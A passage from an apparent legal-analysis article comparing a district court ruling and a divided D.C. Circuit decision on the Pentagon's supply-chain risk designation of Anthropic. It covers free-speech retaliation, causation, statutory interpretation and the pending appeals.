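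The two judges also described the incident over a military operation differently. Judge Lin described it as an executive's question to a contractor. Katsas called it a "dispute" over whether the contract allowed the use, and he thought it had left the Pentagon unsure whether Claude would work as needed. According to Bot Mutiny, he acknowledged Anthropic's suggestion that it was a misunderstanding. But he only needed to find that the Pentagon's doubt was reasonable, and under his reading of section 4713, the Pentagon did not have to suspect Anthropic of bad faith.

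The majority was also more forgiving about procedure. Katsas accepted that Hegseth could reject milder measures and make "a clean break" without studying every possible use of Claude by every major contractor. He also held that any mistake in giving Anthropic notice was harmless, because an earlier chance to object would probably have made no difference. The Pentagon sent Anthropic its supporting materials on 19 March, the company replied, and Hegseth rejected its arguments in June. That reasoning assumes that Hegseth would have rejected the same arguments in February, before he had publicly called the decision final.

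### How the majority explained the exclusion

Katsas used a three-part test for retaliation, which required Anthropic to prove that it engaged in protected speech, that the government took materially adverse action against it, and that the speech caused the action. Anthropic lost only on causation. In the free speech passage that Reason published, Katsas wrote that the company had "satisfied the first and second prongs". The First Amendment "squarely protects" its advocacy on the safe use of AI, and exclusion from the Pentagon's supply chain is plainly adverse.

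Katsas relied mainly on the order of events. Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety since its founding and described its use restrictions as part of its purpose. The Pentagon still worked with it throughout 2024 and 2025 and awarded it the July 2025 contract. It kept negotiating after Amodei published his long essay in January 2026, and acted against Anthropic only after Hegseth set a deadline for accepting "all lawful uses" and Amodei refused. Katsas read Hegseth's post as a complaint about that refusal and concluded that the "nub of this dispute was contractual".

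Katsas's argument is convincing if the question is whether Hegseth punished Anthropic for its general views on AI. The Pentagon had known about those views for two years and kept buying from the company. The ultimatum of 24 February also supports Katsas, because Hegseth offered to drop his threat if Anthropic signed and did not require the company to stay silent.

Katsas defined the speech more narrowly than Judge Lin did. In the introduction to the D.C. Circuit opinion, he wrote that the Pentagon had not acted over Anthropic's "support for greater governmental regulation of AI technology". Judge Lin's finding concerned what Anthropic told officials and the public about its two usage restrictions and the reasons for them. A company could be free to campaign for AI laws and still be penalized for criticizing the Pentagon during a negotiation.

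Katsas addressed that criticism only indirectly. He described Amodei's statement of 26 February as "a final, public refusal" to accept the term, although most of the statement was argument about surveillance and weapons. The passage in Reason does not mention the New York Times interview. It also omits Michael's complaint that Anthropic had become hostile through the press, even though the majority took the Pentagon's reasons largely from his memo.

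That omission is the biggest weakness in the majority's reasoning. Katsas wrote that he could "discern no causal connection" between Anthropic's advocacy and its exclusion. But when the official assessing a supplier cites its statements to the press as one reason for calling it a threat, those statements have some connection to the result. The connection may have been too slight to matter, but a judge who thinks so should explain why.

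Anthropic's own arguments may have made it easier for the majority to focus on the refusal. According to the Clearinghouse's summary of the D.C. Circuit case, the company's emergency motion in March alleged retaliation for its "refusal to remove safety limitations from Claude". If that paraphrase is fair, Anthropic had described the punishment much as the government did, as a response to the company's refusal.

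### The test for causation

Judge Lin asked whether speech was "a substantial motivating factor" and then required the government to prove that it would have acted anyway. Katsas asked whether speech "caused" the exclusion, without saying whether it had to be the only cause, the main one or one of several. Because he found no connection, the burden of proof never shifted to the government.

That difference matters when officials have mixed motives. Under Katsas's approach, a judge who finds a good contractual explanation need not ask whether anger about the speech also contributed. The two courts probably don't disagree about the law, since the Supreme Court's decision in *Mt. Healthy* binds both.

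Katsas could have reached the same result more safely. He could have accepted that Anthropic's public criticism played some part, but held that Hegseth would have excluded the company even if it had stayed quiet, because he had threatened to do so if it refused the term. That argument would have accounted for both the Michael Memo and the ultimatum.

He ended by writing that the First Amendment did not require the Pentagon to continue a contractual relationship it considered a security risk. Anthropic's complaint was about the additional punishment, which under section 4713 included stopping other companies from using Claude in their Pentagon work. It had never claimed that the Pentagon had to keep doing business with it.

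The majority's explanation of Hegseth's motive also fits awkwardly with its account of the risk. Katsas attributed the motive to a contract term, but much of the risk to Claude's training. Accepting "all lawful uses" would have removed two contractual prohibitions without changing the training or any risk it posed.

Katsas's best reply would be that a company that insists on its own limits in a contract is more likely to train them into its next model. That worry is reasonable, but it is a prediction about what Anthropic might do later, and Hegseth apparently thought a signature would be enough to dispel it.

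### How much the majority deferred

Katsas wrote that the president and the secretary must decide "how best to balance the competing risks", according to Stanciuc (2026) in *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's supply chain risk label on Anthropic*. A model without limits might kill the wrong people, and a model with too many might fail soldiers in combat. On this view, judges should leave the choice between those dangers to the executive branch.

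Judge Lin would probably not object to that general principle, since she never ruled on whose view of AI in warfare was right. But deferring to an official's judgment about a danger does not establish why the official acted. Hegseth could have been right that Claude was too unreliable for the military and still have excluded Anthropic to punish it for its criticism.

In practice, a judge who believes the danger was real has less reason to suspect a hidden motive. Katsas found "ample support" for the Pentagon's assessment, so the contractual explanation seemed natural to him. Judge Lin found almost no support for it in her case, so she suspected a pretext.

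### Henderson's dissent

Henderson would have ruled for Anthropic because she concluded that section 4713 did not authorize the exclusion. She therefore did not decide the free speech claim, as Eugene Volokh pointed out in Reason. Only the other two judges rejected it.

Henderson focused on the verbs in section 4713's definition. Courts often read a general word in light of the more specific words around it. Here, "otherwise manipulate" follows "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function", so she thought it covered only deliberate subversion and deception. According to Bot Mutiny, she wrote that Congress did not intend the law to reach "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" that the government dislikes.

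The Clearinghouse's summary of the D.C. Circuit case says instead that she thought Anthropic did fall within the definition. This is evidently a mistake, because she would then have had no statutory reason to dissent.

Henderson's reading has the advantage of setting a clear limit on the law. Katsas's reading could cover any supplier that designs a product not to do something the Pentagon wants. Henderson warned that the company replacing Anthropic would have to "[a]gree to the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat". Katsas's strongest answer is that Congress wrote "any person" and "manipulate" where it had earlier written "adversary" and "subvert", and courts usually assume such changes are deliberate.

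The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group that supported Anthropic in the case, shares some of her concern. In *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), it criticized the decision for widening the definition and leaving contractors less certain of their legal position.

### Comparing the two rulings

| | Judge Lin, 27 August | D.C. Circuit majority, 25 September |
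|---|---|---|
| Actions reviewed | The Presidential Directive, the Hegseth Directive and the Supply Chain Designation | The Section 4713 designation |
| Legal definition of the risk | An "adversary" may "subvert" a system | "Any person" may "manipulate" a product |
| Main danger considered | Secret sabotage by Anthropic | Restrictions that Anthropic openly builds into Claude |
| Evidence | The certified file, both posts, emails, sworn declarations and the government's later conduct | The Pentagon's reasons, Anthropic's declarations, Hegseth's post and his June refusal to reconsider |
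| Protected speech | Statements to officials and the public about the two usage restrictions | Advocacy on AI safety and regulation |
| Reason for the government's action | Anthropic's public criticism | Anthropic's refusal of the contract term |
| Deference | Some, but not to predictions without factual support | The president and the secretary balance the risks |

Both rulings can stand despite most of these differences. According to Bot Mutiny, the majority said it had "no quarrel" with Judge Lin's conclusions under Section 3252. A company that openly limits its product may be a supply chain risk under the broad definition but not under the narrow one. The due process rulings are also compatible, because the Pentagon eventually let Anthropic contest the Section 4713 designation, while Judge Lin was considering wider measures that Anthropic had no chance to contest.

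The different definitions also help explain why the two courts viewed the government's motive so differently. In San Francisco, the government could not give the contract dispute as its only reason without undermining the designation under section 3252, so it had to argue that officials feared sabotage. As Katsas read section 4713, a supplier's open insistence on limits could itself be the risk, so the government could defend the exclusion without claiming that anyone feared sabotage.

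Even so, the courts disagree about Hegseth's motive. He signed both designations on the same day, against the same company and on the advice of the same official. Nothing in either ruling suggests that he used one law to punish speech and the other to enforce a contract demand. If Katsas was right about the motive, Judge Lin was very likely wrong to find that the Supply Chain Designation was retaliation, although the designation would still be unlawful under section 3252.

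The disagreement is less direct over the boycott. Hegseth announced it in the post that Katsas read as being about the contract, but the D.C. Circuit was not reviewing the boycott, and a court could find that Hegseth excluded Anthropic over the contract term and then added the boycott out of anger at its criticism. The disagreement does not extend to Trump, because Katsas made no finding about why the president banned Claude across the government. That ban depends more than the other measures on Judge Lin's First Amendment holding.

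The judges also applied different rules to conflicting evidence. On summary judgment, Judge Lin had to draw justifiable inferences in the government's favor. Katsas was deciding a petition for review of an agency's action, so he had no similar duty to draw them in Anthropic's favor. An ambiguous record could therefore properly lead to a government win in the D.C. Circuit and a trial in Lin's court.

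### Where the appeals stand

On 13 October, Anthropic asked for a rehearing by the panel or the full D.C. Circuit. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), the company argued that the majority had given the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility or bad motive. It also argued that Hegseth had skipped the notice Congress required, and that the decision conflicted with Judge Lin's ruling and earlier precedent.

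Later that month, Leon Panetta, a former CIA director and defense secretary, asked the full court to take the case, along with other former national security officials and a group of Catholic theologians, according to Law360's *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic*. Such support had not been decisive in September, when the opinion listed fifteen friend-of-the-court briefs for Anthropic and one for the government.

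The petition was still pending on 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the full court would probably agree to rehear the case. He cited three major cases since 2018 in which the court had reversed rulings that favored the executive branch. Three cases are a small basis for a forecast, and full-court rehearings are rare, but Henderson's dissent and the majority's broad definition give the other judges good reason to review this case. A rehearing would not by itself lift the designation, since the court refused in April to suspend it.

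The government's paused appeal to the Ninth Circuit, No. 26-2011, concerns only Judge Lin's preliminary injunction. The August ruling replaced that injunction with a permanent one, which normally leaves an appeals court with nothing to decide in such an appeal.

The government needed to file a new appeal to challenge the August ruling itself. Federal rules allow 60 days when the United States is a party, so the deadline was in late October. Bot Mutiny's account of both cases, published on 13 October, mentions no such appeal, but the government still had almost two weeks to file. The account also cites a report in WIRED, a technology magazine, that both rulings could face years of appeals.

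If the Ninth Circuit reviews the August ruling, it will not have to follow Katsas. Federal appeals courts must follow the Supreme Court and their own precedents, but they are not bound by each other's decisions. In April the Ninth Circuit chose to wait for the D.C. Circuit, which suggests that it expected that court's decision to be useful. It could accept Katsas's reading of Hegseth's post, reject it, or decide that it has little bearing on the president's ban and the boycott.

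The government might also invoke the September judgment against Anthropic under issue preclusion, which generally prevents a party from contesting a question it has already litigated and lost against the same opponent. Anthropic could answer that the two courts examined different actions, and that Judge Lin had already decided the question of motive against the government a month earlier. The government's argument would be weaker still if the full D.C. Circuit reheard the case, because a rehearing ordinarily cancels the panel's judgment.

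Either side could eventually ask the Supreme Court to review the case. The justices often take cases to settle disagreements between appeals courts, but they prefer disagreements about what the law means. Whether section 4713 covers a supplier that openly limits its product is a question of law. The justices may well leave the question of why Hegseth blacklisted Anthropic to the lower courts, because it is mostly factual.
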